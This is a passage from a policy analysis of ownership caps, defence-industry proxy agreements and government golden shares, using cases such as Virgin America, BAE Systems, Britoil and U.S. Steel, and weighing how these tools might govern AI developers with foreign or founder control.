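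These stakes bring little formal control. At OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints the directors. Anthropic's plan for its stock market listing limits its ordinary voting shares to a combined 49.9% of the vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A trust elects most of the directors and the founders fill the other seats through a share they own, so a state fund with ordinary shares could not elect any directors. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, where Musk has most of the votes.

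A 25% limit on foreign votes, copied from the airline rule, would therefore change almost nothing at these companies today. It would be useful mainly if their charters later changed.

The more realistic danger is the one in the Virgin and Toshiba cases. Suppose a developer needs $20 billion for a data centre when markets are weak, and the only willing lender is a state fund that already owns 3% of the company. The fund asks for the right to approve large contracts and for the data centre to be in its own country. It gets no new shares or votes, so no cap applies. An official applying an actual-control test would read the loan agreement and could insist that the approval right be removed, as the Department of Transportation did with Virgin's loans. But if the developer has no other lender, it will still give the fund's wishes a lot of weight.

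### Who gains when outsiders lose votes

The main objection to caps is that they protect the people already in charge. If outsiders cannot acquire a large block of votes, nobody can buy a badly run company and replace its managers. This can happen even when the same cap applies to every shareholder. At Volkswagen, the limit was 20%, so no newcomer could outvote a government that already had 20%.

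The effect is stronger when founders are exempt. In the earlier example of a company with 100 shares, a founder with ten supervoting shares had 100 of the 190 votes. A cap on everyone else would not add to that majority, but it would matter once the founder sold a few shares. With five supervoting shares left, the founder would have 50 of 145 votes. A single rival with 60 ordinary shares could outvote the founder, while a rival capped at 20 shares would need allies.

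Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of its shares. Outside shareholders have repeatedly supported proposals to give every share one vote, but Zuckerberg has voted them down. At SpaceX, Musk has had a large majority of the votes with less than half of the equity. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. No foreign state or hostile investor could have outvoted either founder, but neither could anyone else who thought the founder was steering the company's AI work badly.

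Investors have not obviously suffered from arrangements like these. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on US companies that went public with more than one class of stock. Such companies made up about 10% of new listings over four and a half decades and 41% in 2025. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

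This is weak evidence that supervoting stock *causes* better results. Founders can demand extra votes when investors are eager to buy, so the most promising companies are probably the most likely to have supervoting stock. Three years is also a short time to see what happens when a founder who cannot be removed starts making mistakes. Share prices measure returns to investors, so they might well rise if a founder dropped a costly safety commitment.

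A charter can weaken this objection by applying the same limit to founders or by letting their extra votes expire after some years. If it does neither, a cap protects the company's intended governance from investors by making that governance depend more on the founders.

### Caps and the four tests

Ownership caps work well against an outsider who wants to elect the board or force through a merger. They don't prevent control through loans, licences and supply contracts unless someone also applies an actual-control test. The Department of Transportation could insist that Virgin America replace its chief executive only because the airline could not fly without the department's approval. American AI developers don't need government approval to train a model, so an official who objected to a developer's loan agreement would have less leverage.

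An ownership cap is harder to enforce than it looks, because somebody has to find out who is behind each fund and who has options or other side agreements. In the Virgin America case, rival airlines and unions, which had their own reasons to oppose a new competitor, did much of that work. The government let their lawyers and outside experts read Virgin America's confidential documents. AI companies might be equally keen to investigate one another, but a government would have to be careful about letting them see a competitor's contracts.

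Whether anyone is willing to enforce a cap depends on who is in charge of it. A board that needs money will find it hard to turn away an investor, so a cap in a company's own charter is likely to be weakest when the company is in financial crisis. A regulator does not need the money itself, though the government above it may want the investment.

Some ownership and voting limits have lasted and others have not. The airline limit is still in force, but a court struck down Volkswagen's voting cap, and Congress opened reactor ownership to companies from most rich countries. A cap in a company's charter is easier to remove than one set by law if the shareholders it restrains can vote to change the charter.

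The cases suggest that caps can keep an outside investor from formally taking over if somebody traces the real owners. Caps are much less reliable against an investor whose money the company cannot do without.

Researchers could get better evidence by finding decisions on which a capped investor disagreed with the rest of the board, and checking who won. For Virgin America, they would need to study board minutes and arguments over the brand licence between 2007 and 2016. They would also need to read AI developers' agreements with state funds and other large backers, but most of these agreements are private. If capped investors got their way about as often as uncapped investors who had put in similar amounts of money, the caps would be achieving very little.

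## Do proxy boards shield a company from its foreign owner?

US defence rules let a foreigner own all of a contractor, as long as approved Americans vote the shares or guard the classified work. Auditors have examined these arrangements several times since the 1990s, but have focused more on protecting secrets than on who makes the business decisions.

### From disclosure to a finding

A company that wants a security clearance must fill in a form about its foreign owners, directors, contracts and revenue, and update it when something important changes. Since May 2025 it has also had to trace the full ownership of any holder with 5% or more, cite the clauses that give foreigners special powers, and describe any side letters (Squire Patton Boggs, *New More Comprehensive Standard Form*, 2025). The February 2026 version has nine questions, and answering yes to any of them triggers a review (Jones,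 *FOCI and the SF-328*).

DCSA then decides whether the company is under FOCI, using the test in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*. As under the CFIUS rule, a foreign interest's power over the company counts even if unused, but here the foreign interest's decisions must also be able to expose classified information or harm the company's work on a classified contract. Influence over the choice of a single director can count. DCSA also considers any record of spying on US targets, how sensitive the information is, and whether a foreign government is among the owners.

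A company under FOCI cannot get a clearance until it has put protective measures in place. A company that already has a clearance may keep it while the measures are negotiated if nothing suggests that classified information is at risk. Where the influence comes from money or contracts, DCSA can have the company change a loan agreement, clear problem debts, find other customers or separate the unit that does classified work. These powers would apply to influence from lenders that an ownership cap does not cover.

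### Five instruments

Where the influence comes from shares, DCSA chooses among five instruments, from a simple board resolution to a voting trust.

| Instrument | Foreign owner's position | Who votes its shares | Who sits on the board | What the owner may learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too small to elect a director | The owner | Nobody for the owner | What other shareholders learn |
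| Security control agreement | A minority holder with a right to a seat | The owner | The owner's director and at least one approved outsider | Business information, through its director |
| Special security agreement | Owns or effectively controls the company | The owner | One or two directors for the owner, three approved outsiders, and one or two cleared officers | Business information, through its directors |
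| Proxy agreement | Owns or effectively controls the company | Three approved US citizens | The three proxy holders and the people they elect | Little beyond the few major decisions it must approve |
| Voting trust | Owns or effectively controls the company | Three approved trustees, who also hold legal title | The three trustees and the people they elect | Little beyond the few major decisions it must approve |

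None of the five arrangements lets the owner see classified information without authorisation. A special security agreement also limits the company's own access. The company needs a government finding that access is in the national interest before it can see Top Secret material and some other especially sensitive categories. Proxy agreements and voting trusts carry no such limit, because they separate the owner from the company more completely.

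Under every instrument, the company's board and senior managers must certify their compliance each year, and DCSA inspects the company as it would any cleared contractor. Under the four formal agreements, a committee of cleared directors also oversees security. It handles visits from the owner and supervises a plan for e-mail, phone and video contact. DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year to discuss problems. The inspectors look for risks to classified work, so they have little reason to ask whether the owner was behind an ordinary product launch.

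### Inside 14 companies

GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) is the fullest public account of how the outsiders behave. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 54 foreign-owned contractors under voting trusts, proxy agreements or special security agreements, with 657 classified contracts worth $5.4 billion. It then studied 13 of them and one company with a unique agreement. The auditors read board minutes, visitor logs and international phone bills, and interviewed managers, security staff and the approved outsiders. They did not choose the companies at random, so the results may not hold for the rest. They also did not try to find out whether any secrets had leaked.

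The outsiders took an active part in management and security at only two of the 14 companies. At six, their monitoring ranged from limited to almost nonexistent. They typically attended four meetings a year and left the handling of most visits to the company's security officer, an employee who often knew little about the technology. At one company under a special security agreement, the owner's representatives made 236 visits in a year, lasting about a week on average. Reports on such meetings usually named the people and the programme but did not describe the technical discussion. When officials suggested closer monitoring at two companies, some of the outsiders flatly refused. They had held important positions in government and industry, and did not think such detailed work was their role.

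Some owners also kept influence over the business. One company with proxy holders regularly sent its strategic plan and budget to its foreign parent, which rejected at least one plan and demanded closer collaboration. At another, the parent picked the chief executive, and the proxy holders approved the choice after asking about the candidate's background. That company's board had not met in person for four years. A third company owed its parent more than the company was worth. The rules already required such companies to be financially independent of their owners, and an official admitted that the security agency should have dealt with the debt.

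The outside directors could be useful when somebody brought them a problem. At one company, the president overruled a security officer who wanted a new procedure. The officer complained to the outside directors, who made the company adopt the procedure. They already had the formal power to do this, but they could use it only because an employee was confident enough to go over the president's head.

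The Defense Department accepted much of the report but denied that the outsiders had done so little. Some rules are now tighter. For example, the department's current regulation expressly holds outside directors to the same standard of independence as proxy holders, which the 1996 regulation did not.

### Would anyone notice a failure?

Nine years later, GAO's *Industrial Security* (2005) examined oversight by the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor. GAO reviewed 27 case files, interviewed staff, and found that the agency could not show that its oversight was good enough. The agency relied on companies to report their own foreign ties, and some reported them months late or not at all. One contractor hired a foreign citizen as its president, and the agency learned of it nine months later from the company's website. At another, a foreigner had been on the board for 15 months before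 GAO told the agency. The agency did not know how many companies were operating under protective measures.

The Defense Department replied that its oversight was adequate. It rejected seven of the eight recommendations and accepted part of the other. GAO answered that the department had offered no evidence for its confidence.

GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018) reported that the agency had become better at identifying companies with possible foreign influence but was short of resources. The shortage continued, and in 2023 DCSA estimated that it could carry out the required oversight for only 25–30% of cleared industry, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). It has since added staff and completed 4,634 security reviews in 2025, but it oversees more than 12,500 facilities. Delay seems to matter, because officials said they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities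 for every year a review is late.

None of this work since 1996 has looked as closely at the approved outsiders themselves. In a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for a study of how companies choose and pay these directors, whether the same people serve on many boards, and whether anything stops foreign owners from influencing them. GAO does not appear to have published an answer. Its 2026 report does not respond to the letter, because the audit began ten months earlier at the request of the House of Representatives.

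### BAE Systems and T-Mobile

BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of a British arms manufacturer, has long operated under a special security agreement. BAE Systems describes it as an agreement between the subsidiary, its parent and the US government, under which outside directors help oversee compliance with security and export rules. According to BAE Systems' *Outside Directors*, Jonathan Greenert, a retired admiral who led the US Navy from 2011 to 2015, chairs the board.

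The agreement has plainly allowed a foreign-owned company to win sensitive work, but how well it has kept secrets from the parent is less clear. In March 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general criticised the oversight of BAE's work on the F-35 fighter. Officials had been too deferential when BAE refused them information that the security agreement required it to provide, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Security Oversight Lacking, Says IG*. The inspector general also warned that classified information might have been compromised. The office withdrew the report that October, which inspectors general rarely do, according to Center for Public Integrity's *IG Hopes Report Will Just Go Away* (2008). It had lacked "sufficient appropriate evidence" for its conclusion, according to the memo quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD IG Gives Mea Culpa*. The public therefore has no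 proof of a leak, but also no completed audit that ruled one out.

Britain is also a close ally, so BAE's record is weak evidence about hostile owners. But allied owners can be a risk too. US intelligence agencies told GAO in the 1990s that some allies were spying on American industry. Agents of one ally had apparently stolen technical information for a company that owned a US contractor that did Top Secret work under a proxy agreement. GAO reported no leak from that contractor.

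CFIUS can require similar protections at companies that do no classified work. T-Mobile, which Germany's Deutsche Telekom controls, signed a security agreement with the US government in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. In August 2024 the Treasury Department, which chairs CFIUS, disclosed that the committee had fined T-Mobile $60 million for breaching the agreement. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data in 2020 and 2021, and to report some incidents promptly. The company blamed technical problems during the merger and said the data had never left the law enforcement community.

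The case was about data security, not a German attempt to steer the company. It shows that the government can punish a breach, but also that punishment may be slow and cost the company little. The fine was the largest CFIUS had ever announced, yet it came to less than 0.1% of T-Mobile's annual revenue. Government agencies monitor these agreements, often with outside auditors whom the company pays. Warren also asked in the letter whether the agencies have enough staff and authority for this work. Officials can refuse a security plan they don't trust, as they did with TikTok's.

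### Few known failures

The public knows of few cases in which a foreign owner obtained secrets through one of these contractors, but that could reflect either effective safeguards or weak detection. In fiscal 2025 DCSA documented 815 security violations across all cleared contractors, and GAO notes that contractors themselves reported most of them. Most of the violations involved classified information turning up on an unclassified computer system. A company has good reason to report such an accident, but less reason to report that a director keeps giving in to the foreign owner, which it may not consider a violation.

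A good reply to this objection is that DCSA can revoke a contractor's clearance, and a contractor without one cannot do classified work. Losing that work would be a disaster for a company like BAE's subsidiary, and the foreign parent would lose money too. An owner who bought the contractor for its profits should therefore want it to obey the rules even when no inspector is watching.

That is probably true of most commercial owners, but it is less convincing for a state that wants the technology more than the dividends. The threat must also be believable, and the government often needs its contractors. At the time of GAO's study in the 1990s, at least 12 of the 33 companies under special security agreements were doing highly classified work under exceptions to the usual ban. In 2005 some field offices told GAO that they rarely suspended the clearance of a company that was cooperating, although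 their guidance required them to.

DCSA could find out more by inspecting a random sample of foreign-owned contractors more thoroughly than usual and comparing the results with what those companies had reported. If the inspectors found little that the companies hadn't reported, the good record would be much stronger evidence.

### An AI developer with a foreign fund

Suppose an American AI developer has classified contracts and seven directors. A foreign state fund owns 12% of the voting shares and has a right to one board seat.

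The developer would have to disclose the stake, who owns the fund, and the fund's right to a board seat. DCSA would then probably find the developer under FOCI and ask for a security control agreement. In its examples, DCSA uses a board resolution for a British investor with 10% and no seat, and a security control agreement for a Danish company with 25% and a right to a seat. The seat therefore matters more than the exact percentage. A resolution might be enough if the fund gave up its right to the seat. DCSA might require stronger measures if the fund could veto board decisions, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation Commercial Space Era*.

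The company with the unique agreement in GAO's 1996 study shows why vetoes matter. Four foreign investors together owned 49% of this aerospace company, and each had a director who could alone block 16 kinds of decision, including the annual budget and the strategic plan. The French government held a 12.25% stake, apparently in the same company. The Pentagon's security agency wanted controls at least as strict as those in a special security agreement, but more senior officials overruled it and accepted an arrangement with no approved outsiders on the board.

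Under a security control agreement, the fund in the example would still vote its shares. Its director would attend ordinary board meetings, hear about the next training run, and vote on the budget and the choice of chief executive. An approved outsider would hold another seat, and the committee of cleared directors would keep classified work away from the fund.

The agreement might do little to protect the model. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. If the developer sells the same model to ordinary customers, the weights are probably unclassified. The agreement would include export controls, but these help only if export law covers the weights. The fund's director would have no automatic right to a copy, but could argue for licensing the model to a company in the fund's country, or for running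 it in a data centre there, and would need only three other votes.

Owners have obtained unclassified technology in this way before. GAO found two companies under special security agreements whose foreign owners used export licences to make them share technology that their managers wanted to keep. One of the owners later used its subsidiary's technology to bid against it for a US Army contract. Those owners had far more power than a fund with a 12% stake would have, but the agreements let them use that power because the technology was not classified.

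A rule the Pentagon proposed in May 2026 would extend FOCI disclosure and mitigation to many unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million, according to Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026). It would affect nearly 40,000 companies. In July the rule was still a proposal, and a Senate committee wanted to lower the threshold to $500,000. But the rule would generally exempt commercial products and services unless an official saw a security risk, so a developer that sold the Pentagon the same model it sold to other customers might escape it.

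Even without the exemption, the proposed test, as DLA Piper (2026) describes it, mainly covers sensitive data and systems and whether foreign influence could harm the contractor's work for the Pentagon. It would often not cover the developer's choice of what to train or release for other customers. Wider checks could also discourage companies from taking defence work. Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contractors and Efforts to Mitigate Foreign Influence* (2026) lists scaling them back to attract more companies as another option for Congress.

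### A founder is not a foreign interest

The legal test requires a foreign interest, so an American founder with 60% of the developer's votes would not meet it. DCSA could not use these rules to give the founder's votes to proxy holders, however badly the founder ran the company. The founder could also hold a clearance and sit on the security committee.

Suppose the founder orders the release of a commercial model before staff finish testing it for dangerous capabilities. No classified information is at risk, and the developer still fulfils its contracts. The approved outsider can vote against the release like any other director, but the security agreement gives the outsider no extra power to stop it.

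A founder could agree to put their votes in a private trust with independent trustees, copying the structure of a defence voting trust. But no agency would approve the trustees or inspect their work, and a founder who wanted to keep control would not sign. The US government could try to impose the same arrangement through a new law or a contract condition. Officials would then vet the people who control an American company, so a safeguard against the founder could become a way for the government to steer the company.

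### What the outsiders can stop

Proxy holders have the formal power to overrule management on almost everything, while an outside director under a security control agreement has one vote and a place on the security committee. But both are there for a limited purpose. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* tells them to act in the company's best interests in a way consistent with US national security. Three proxy holders at an AI developer could legally stop a reckless release, but they might well think they should allow it if it looked profitable and posed no obvious threat to national security.

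They could also learn about it too late if they met only every three months. A 1993 government survey that GAO cites found that the most successful outsiders had their own ways of checking whether the company was following its security agreement, while those who relied mainly on management did worse. At an AI developer, independent checking would probably mean talking to the people who train and test the models, as well as reading executives' reports.

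Proxy holders' willingness to enforce the security agreement depends partly on who pays them. One proxy holder in the 1996 study received $50,000 a year for that role and about $272,000 in all, because he was also the company's part-time chief executive. When investigators looked into possible breaches of the agreement, the company's proxy holders refused to let them interview employees without company supervision, saying they owed this to the company. A senior Pentagon official ruled that the refusal itself broke the agreement. The chief executive had also hidden an earlier business connection with the owners that made him ineligible to be a proxy holder, yet he remained one.

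Most of the special security agreements in that study let the foreign owner replace any director for any reason. One owner dismissed two presidents in a row. The first attributed the dismissal to trying to enforce the agreement, but the owner blamed poor business results, and the outside directors accepted this. The Pentagon has since written terms that require its approval before an owner can remove a director. But a company needs these protections only as long as it wants a clearance. When an agreement expires, the owner could presumably refuse to renew it and give up the clearance. A traditional arms manufacturer would then lose much of its business, but an AI developer with mostly commercial customers might be able to absorb the loss.

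## Do governments use golden shares, and for their stated purpose?

A golden share is harder for a company to escape than a security agreement, which a defence contractor can escape by giving up its clearance. The government's powers are part of the company's charter, which lists the decisions that need the written consent of the share's holder. Changing the list also needs the holder's consent, so the other shareholders cannot remove the veto on their own. The holder usually gets no dividends and no ordinary vote.

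Most golden shares protect an ownership cap. Some also cover the sale of important assets or the closure of plants, or let the government appoint a director.

### The British shares

Britain made golden shares popular in the 1980s, when it was selling state companies and worried about who might buy them. In correspondence published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, ministers distinguished two uses. Some shares would keep a company under British control permanently, for defence or strategic reasons. Others would protect a newly privatised company from takeover while it adjusted to the private sector, and ministers expected to give these up fairly soon.

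The golden share in BAE Systems is permanent. Under BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025), the business secretary holds one £1 share, which mainly protects a rule that no foreigner may have an interest in more than 15% of the votes. If the directors believe that somebody has gone over the limit, they send that holder a notice giving 21 days to sell the excess. The shares named in the notice lose their votes immediately, and the company sells them if the holder does not. Informal understandings about how to vote can count towards the limit. If the directors make reasonable enquiries and still cannot tell whether someone has an interest in certain shares, they must assume that the person does. This rule addresses the problem of tracing owners, which took so much work in the Virgin America case.

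BAE also used to limit the total shareholding of all foreigners combined. The limit was 15% in 1985, according to Hansard (1985), the official record of the British Parliament. BAE asked the government to raise it that year, and ministers agreed in 1989 (Hansard, 1989). By 2002 the limit was 49.5%, and that March BAE announced that the government had consented to abolishing it (BAE Systems, 2002). The government also gave up its right to appoint a director. A month later foreigners held 49.86% of the shares, according to BAE Systems' *Level of Foreign-held Shares* (2002). The government may have been right that thousands of scattered foreign shareholders do not control a company. But the golden share only stopped BAE from loosening the limit without the government's consent, which it gave in 1989 and again in 2002.

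Rolls-Royce, which makes the nuclear propulsion units for British submarines, has the same 15% limit on any one foreign holder. Its *Articles of Association* (2022) also require the government, as golden shareholder, to consent before the company winds itself up or disposes of a material part of the group or of the submarine business. "Material" means at least 25% of the net assets or average profits. Neither company needs its golden shareholder's permission to launch a product or take on a customer.

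The minister doesn't enforce the foreign limit, either. In 1994, when bidders were competing for the submarine builder VSEL, a defence minister told Parliament that the company's board was responsible for enforcing a similar limit (Hansard, 1994).

### Britoil

Nigel Lawson created a much stronger share in 1982, as energy secretary, when the government privatised the North Sea oil company Britoil. He told Parliament that it would be "the most formidable deterrent" to any buyer the government considered unacceptable. If anyone bid for or gained control of more than half of Britoil, the government could outvote all other shareholders combined on any resolution.

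BP tested the Britoil golden share five years later. On 18 December 1987 the Treasury announced that "in present circumstances" it would use the share to stop any bidder from gaining control of Britoil's board. Lawson, by then Chancellor, repeated this in January but would not promise that Britoil would stay independent (Hansard (1988)). BP went ahead anyway, and on 1 February Lawson told Parliament that the company had agreed to buy enough shares to take its holding to nearly 54% (Hansard (1988)).

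Three weeks later Lawson let BP keep Britoil in return for promises that he described to Parliament (Hansard 1988). BP would raise the recoverable reserves in Britoil's fields by at least 5%. Together the two companies would spend at least £300 million a year on North Sea exploration by 1990, up from about £200 million. BP would run several of its businesses from Glasgow and keep total jobs in Glasgow and Aberdeen from falling. The government would have a say in choosing Britoil's chairman and most of its non-executive directors. Ministers would not use the golden share as long as BP complied, but they could replace the whole board if it did not.

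John Smith, speaking for the Labour opposition, called this "window dressing", since ministers had told Parliament in 1982 that the share would safeguard Britoil's independence, and Britoil would now be a BP subsidiary. Lawson replied that he had only ever promised to keep out *unacceptable* owners, and that BP was thoroughly acceptable. The 1982 record supported both men. Lawson had spoken of unacceptable buyers, but a day later a Scottish Office minister told Parliament that the share would protect Britoil's independence. The share's stated purpose was loose enough to be easily satisfied.

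The promises had some effect. When the government gave up the share in July 1990, the energy minister Peter Morrison reported that reserves were up 24.5% and that BP had added a net total of about 500 jobs in Scotland (Hansard (1990)). But a committee of MPs had advised keeping the share for the time being, and was not convinced that BP had respected the spirit of its promises on Scottish jobs. McGregor reported in the Glasgow *Herald* that ministers took a much softer line with BP than the committee had. When the opposition objected that BP's drilling figures included wells on acreage it had since sold, Morrison answered that somebody would still drill them.

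It's hard to say how much of this BP would have done anyway. Oil companies drill more when prices recover, and prices had collapsed in 1986. But a government with no golden share would have had less to bargain with, and BP wrote a 32-paragraph letter to remove this one as an obstacle.

### Jaguar

The government issued a golden share in Jaguar at privatisation in 1984 to protect a rule that nobody could hold more than 15% of the carmaker, and the share was due to lapse at the end of 1990 (Hansard (1986)). By the autumn of 1989, Ford and General Motors were interested in the company. On 31 October, 14 months before the share was due to lapse, the trade secretary Nicholas Ridley announced that he would agree to lift the limit if 75% of the votes at a shareholders' meeting supported the change (Hansard (1989)).

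Bryan Gould, Labour's trade spokesman, asked why Ridley had not first used the golden share to get assurances from the bidders, as Lawson had from BP. Ridley replied that the board and shareholders should decide what was best for the company, and that a buyer could wait for the share to expire anyway. He added that the share had never given ministers control over where Jaguar built its cars or did its research. But Gould himself had written to Ridley in September suggesting that it might be better to end the uncertainty than to wait for the share to lapse.

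Within days, Ford agreed to buy Jaguar. Honest John's *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* (1989) reported that General Motors dropped out, saying nobody could justify Ford's price.

Ridley had a point about his bargaining position. Lawson could threaten to replace Britoil's board, and his share had no expiry date, whereas Ridley could only refuse to lift a cap that would expire in 14 months. But Ridley also thought it would be wrong in principle to use a golden share to influence research or jobs, so a stronger share might have made no difference.

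### Portugal and Brazil

Portugal is the clearest case of a government using its veto against the shareholders' wishes. When it privatised Portugal Telecom, it kept 500 golden shares in a company with more than a billion ordinary ones. In June 2010 the Spanish company Telefónica offered €7.15 billion for Portugal Telecom's stake in Vivo, Brazil's largest mobile operator. Holders of just under 70% of the shares voted, and 73.9% of those votes were in favour (Telecompaper, *Portugal govt blocks Vivo sale to Telefonica*). The government had asked state-owned bank shareholders to vote against the sale but feared this would not be enough (*An Iberian falling out*), so it used its golden shares to block the sale. The prime minister said he was acting "in the national interest" (Hatton, 2010, *Portugal blocks Telefonica bid for Vivo*).

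The veto held for four weeks. Eight days after it was cast, the EU's highest court ruled that the shares were illegal. Telefónica then threatened arbitration to end the joint venture through which the two companies owned Vivo, according to De Brauw's *Telefónica acquires Portugal Telecom's stake in Vivo*, an account by Telefónica's own lawyers. On 28 July Portugal Telecom agreed to sell for €7.5 billion, as Telecompaper's *PT to sell Vivo to Telefonica, buy stake in Oi* (2010) reported. This was about 5% more than Telefónica had offered before the veto, and it could pay €2 billion of this more than a year later. Portugal Telecom also arranged to buy into Oi, another Brazilian operator. The government failed if it wanted to keep Vivo, but succeeded if it wanted a better price and a continuing presence in Brazil.

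Portugal's veto of the sale of a stake in a Brazilian mobile operator did not match the purpose it had given for its golden shares. According to Courthouse News, Portugal argued in court that the shares would keep the phone network running in a crisis, a war or a terrorist attack. It is hard to see how the sale would have threatened that network.

Brazil kept a golden share in the aircraft maker Embraer when it privatised the company in 1994. The share let the government veto a change of control or changes to military programmes. In 2018 Boeing and Embraer agreed that Boeing would buy 80% of the commercial aircraft business for about $4.2 billion, while Embraer kept its defence business. Brazil's new president, Jair Bolsonaro, announced in January 2019 that he would not veto the deal. Boeing withdrew in 2020 for its own reasons.

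Brazil never used its veto over Boeing's deal with Embraer, but the deal's structure suggests that the golden share mattered. Brazilian officials said from the start that they would not let a foreign company control all of Embraer, and the two companies negotiated a deal that left Embraer in control of its military work. The companies might have done the same without a golden share, since the Brazilian air force was a major customer.

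### What the European court allows

The court that ruled against Portugal allows golden shares only if a legitimate interest, such as securing energy supplies in a crisis, justifies the restriction on investors, the same test it applied to Volkswagen's voting cap. The government's powers must go no further than necessary, and investors must be able to tell from precise, objective criteria when it might use them.

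The European Court of Justice (2002) applied this test to France and Belgium on the same day. France had a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Investors needed the economy minister's approval before their holdings passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of the shares or votes, and the minister could stop the company from selling or pledging its majority stakes in four subsidiaries. The court accepted France's aim of securing its oil supplies, but held that the minister's discretion was too wide because nobody could know in advance what would lead the minister to refuse, according to European Sources Online's *European Court of Justice rules on 'golden shares'* (2002).

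Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies survived legal challenge. The *EU Corporate Law Developments Newsletter* (2002), from the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, explains how they differed from other golden shares. Belgium could not stop anyone from buying shares. The companies had to notify it before transferring or pledging strategic pipelines and other infrastructure, and it could object. Two government representatives on the board could also ask for decisions to be annulled if they went against national energy policy. They had to act within tight time limits, and the companies could challenge the result in court.

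Portugal failed because it could not explain how its veto would protect public security. Its golden shares covered major company decisions in general, whereas Belgium's were tied to particular assets and a particular policy.

The Belgian design is a good model for a European government that wants a golden share in an AI developer. The terms would be harder to draft than for a gas network, because the locations of pipelines are known, while a list of dangerous AI capabilities could be out of date within a year.

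### China's 1% shares

China uses small stakes, which it calls special management shares, to get board seats at internet companies. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund backed by China's internet regulator, bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance that held licences for the group's domestic apps. The stake came with the right to appoint one of three directors, and the state chose an official with a background in propaganda. In January 2023 another company linked to the same fund took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary and also got a board seat.

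The state holds these shares in subsidiaries rather than parent companies, so it has no formal vote on the group's strategy. The shares seem to be meant for supervising what these companies publish, and a director can learn in advance of decisions that a regulator would only hear about afterwards.

Outsiders can't tell how often these directors have blocked anything. Even if they could, it would be hard to tell how much the shares add, because the Chinese government can also withdraw a licence, fine a company or stop a stock market listing. In 2020, without using a golden share, regulators forced Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, to abandon its listing.

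### U.S. Steel

American governments have rarely held golden shares. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who reviewed foreign investments, told S&P Global that it was "not normal" for the government to receive shares in a company it was reviewing. Nippon Steel agreed to a golden share in 2025 because it might otherwise have lost its deal to buy U.S. Steel, according to PublicSource. Nippon Steel also promised to invest $11 billion in U.S. Steel's plants.

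According to PublicSource, the government can veto plant closures, cuts to that investment, and moving production or jobs abroad. AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025) also lists vetoes over changing U.S. Steel's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh and relocating the company outside the United States. Most of these powers protect jobs and investment in Pennsylvania, a state that both parties badly wanted to win, and few concern military secrets.

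It is less clear who will hold the power in future. While Trump is president, the charter requires written consent from Trump personally or from a chosen representative, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*. After that, the charter passes the veto to the Treasury and Commerce Departments and does not mention future presidents. But a White House official said that later presidents could take it over themselves, according to Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025). The difference may matter little to a future president who controls both departments.

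Trump delegated the vetoes to William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade. The government's director was David Shapiro, the chief counsel of a Commerce Department office that promotes investment. Both appointments last only while the men work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. Shapiro is independent of Nippon Steel but not of the government, although PublicSource described his post as one for an "independent director".

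In the only widely reported use of the veto power, the government kept the Illinois plant open. That fits the purpose given in Trump's letter, which is to make sure that U.S. Steel "continues operating its United States-based production facilities". The R Street Institute objects that the plant was losing money. Trump would answer that national security depends on American steelmaking, as he wrote at the start of the letter, but that argument would justify keeping almost any steel plant open. The share makes it easy to check whether the government has prevented a closure, but not whether doing so made the country safer.

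### What an unused veto means

Governments have used golden shares much less often than critics such as R Street expect. Two explanations would produce the same small number of vetoes. The shares may deter companies from proposing anything the government would block, or ministers may dislike stopping profitable deals and find reasons to allow them.

Jaguar offers some evidence of deterrence. Ford and General Motors had been interested in the company for months, but Ford agreed to a takeover only after Ridley said he would lift the limit. Britoil is evidence for the other explanation. BP had read the Treasury's warning and kept buying, and Smith was probably right that it had guessed how firmly the government would stand. Deterrence lasts only while buyers expect a minister to refuse, so each time a minister backs down, the next threat is less believable. After Ridley's announcement, Gould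 asked whether it was now "an open season on all golden shares". The trade secretary held six at the time, including those in British Telecom, British Steel and Rolls-Royce (Hansard (1989)).

However, neither case involved a buyer that the government feared. BP was British, and Ford had been making cars in Britain for more than 75 years. Lawson claimed that the share had also prevented any foreign acquisition of Britoil. That could be true, but there is no list of foreign companies that considered bidding and decided not to. A government might well be firmer if a hostile state wanted to buy a submarine builder. I would expect the same if the target were an AI developer, though this is untested.

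Statistical work doesn't settle whether governments use golden shares for their stated purpose. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2009) covers 141 privatised companies in OECD countries. At the end of 2000, governments still controlled 62.4% of them through large stakes or special powers. Countries with English-style common law tended to use golden shares, while those with civil law, such as France and Italy, tended to keep large stakes. Investors valued the companies under government control no less than the others.

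This counts somewhat against R Street's prediction that any government stake damages a company. But governments may have chosen to keep control of the stronger companies, which would hide some of the damage. The valuation result also covers ordinary shareholdings, not just golden shares. More importantly, someone designing a safeguard for an AI developer needs to know which decisions governments changed. The study did not record this; it measured who held power at the companies and what investors thought they were worth.

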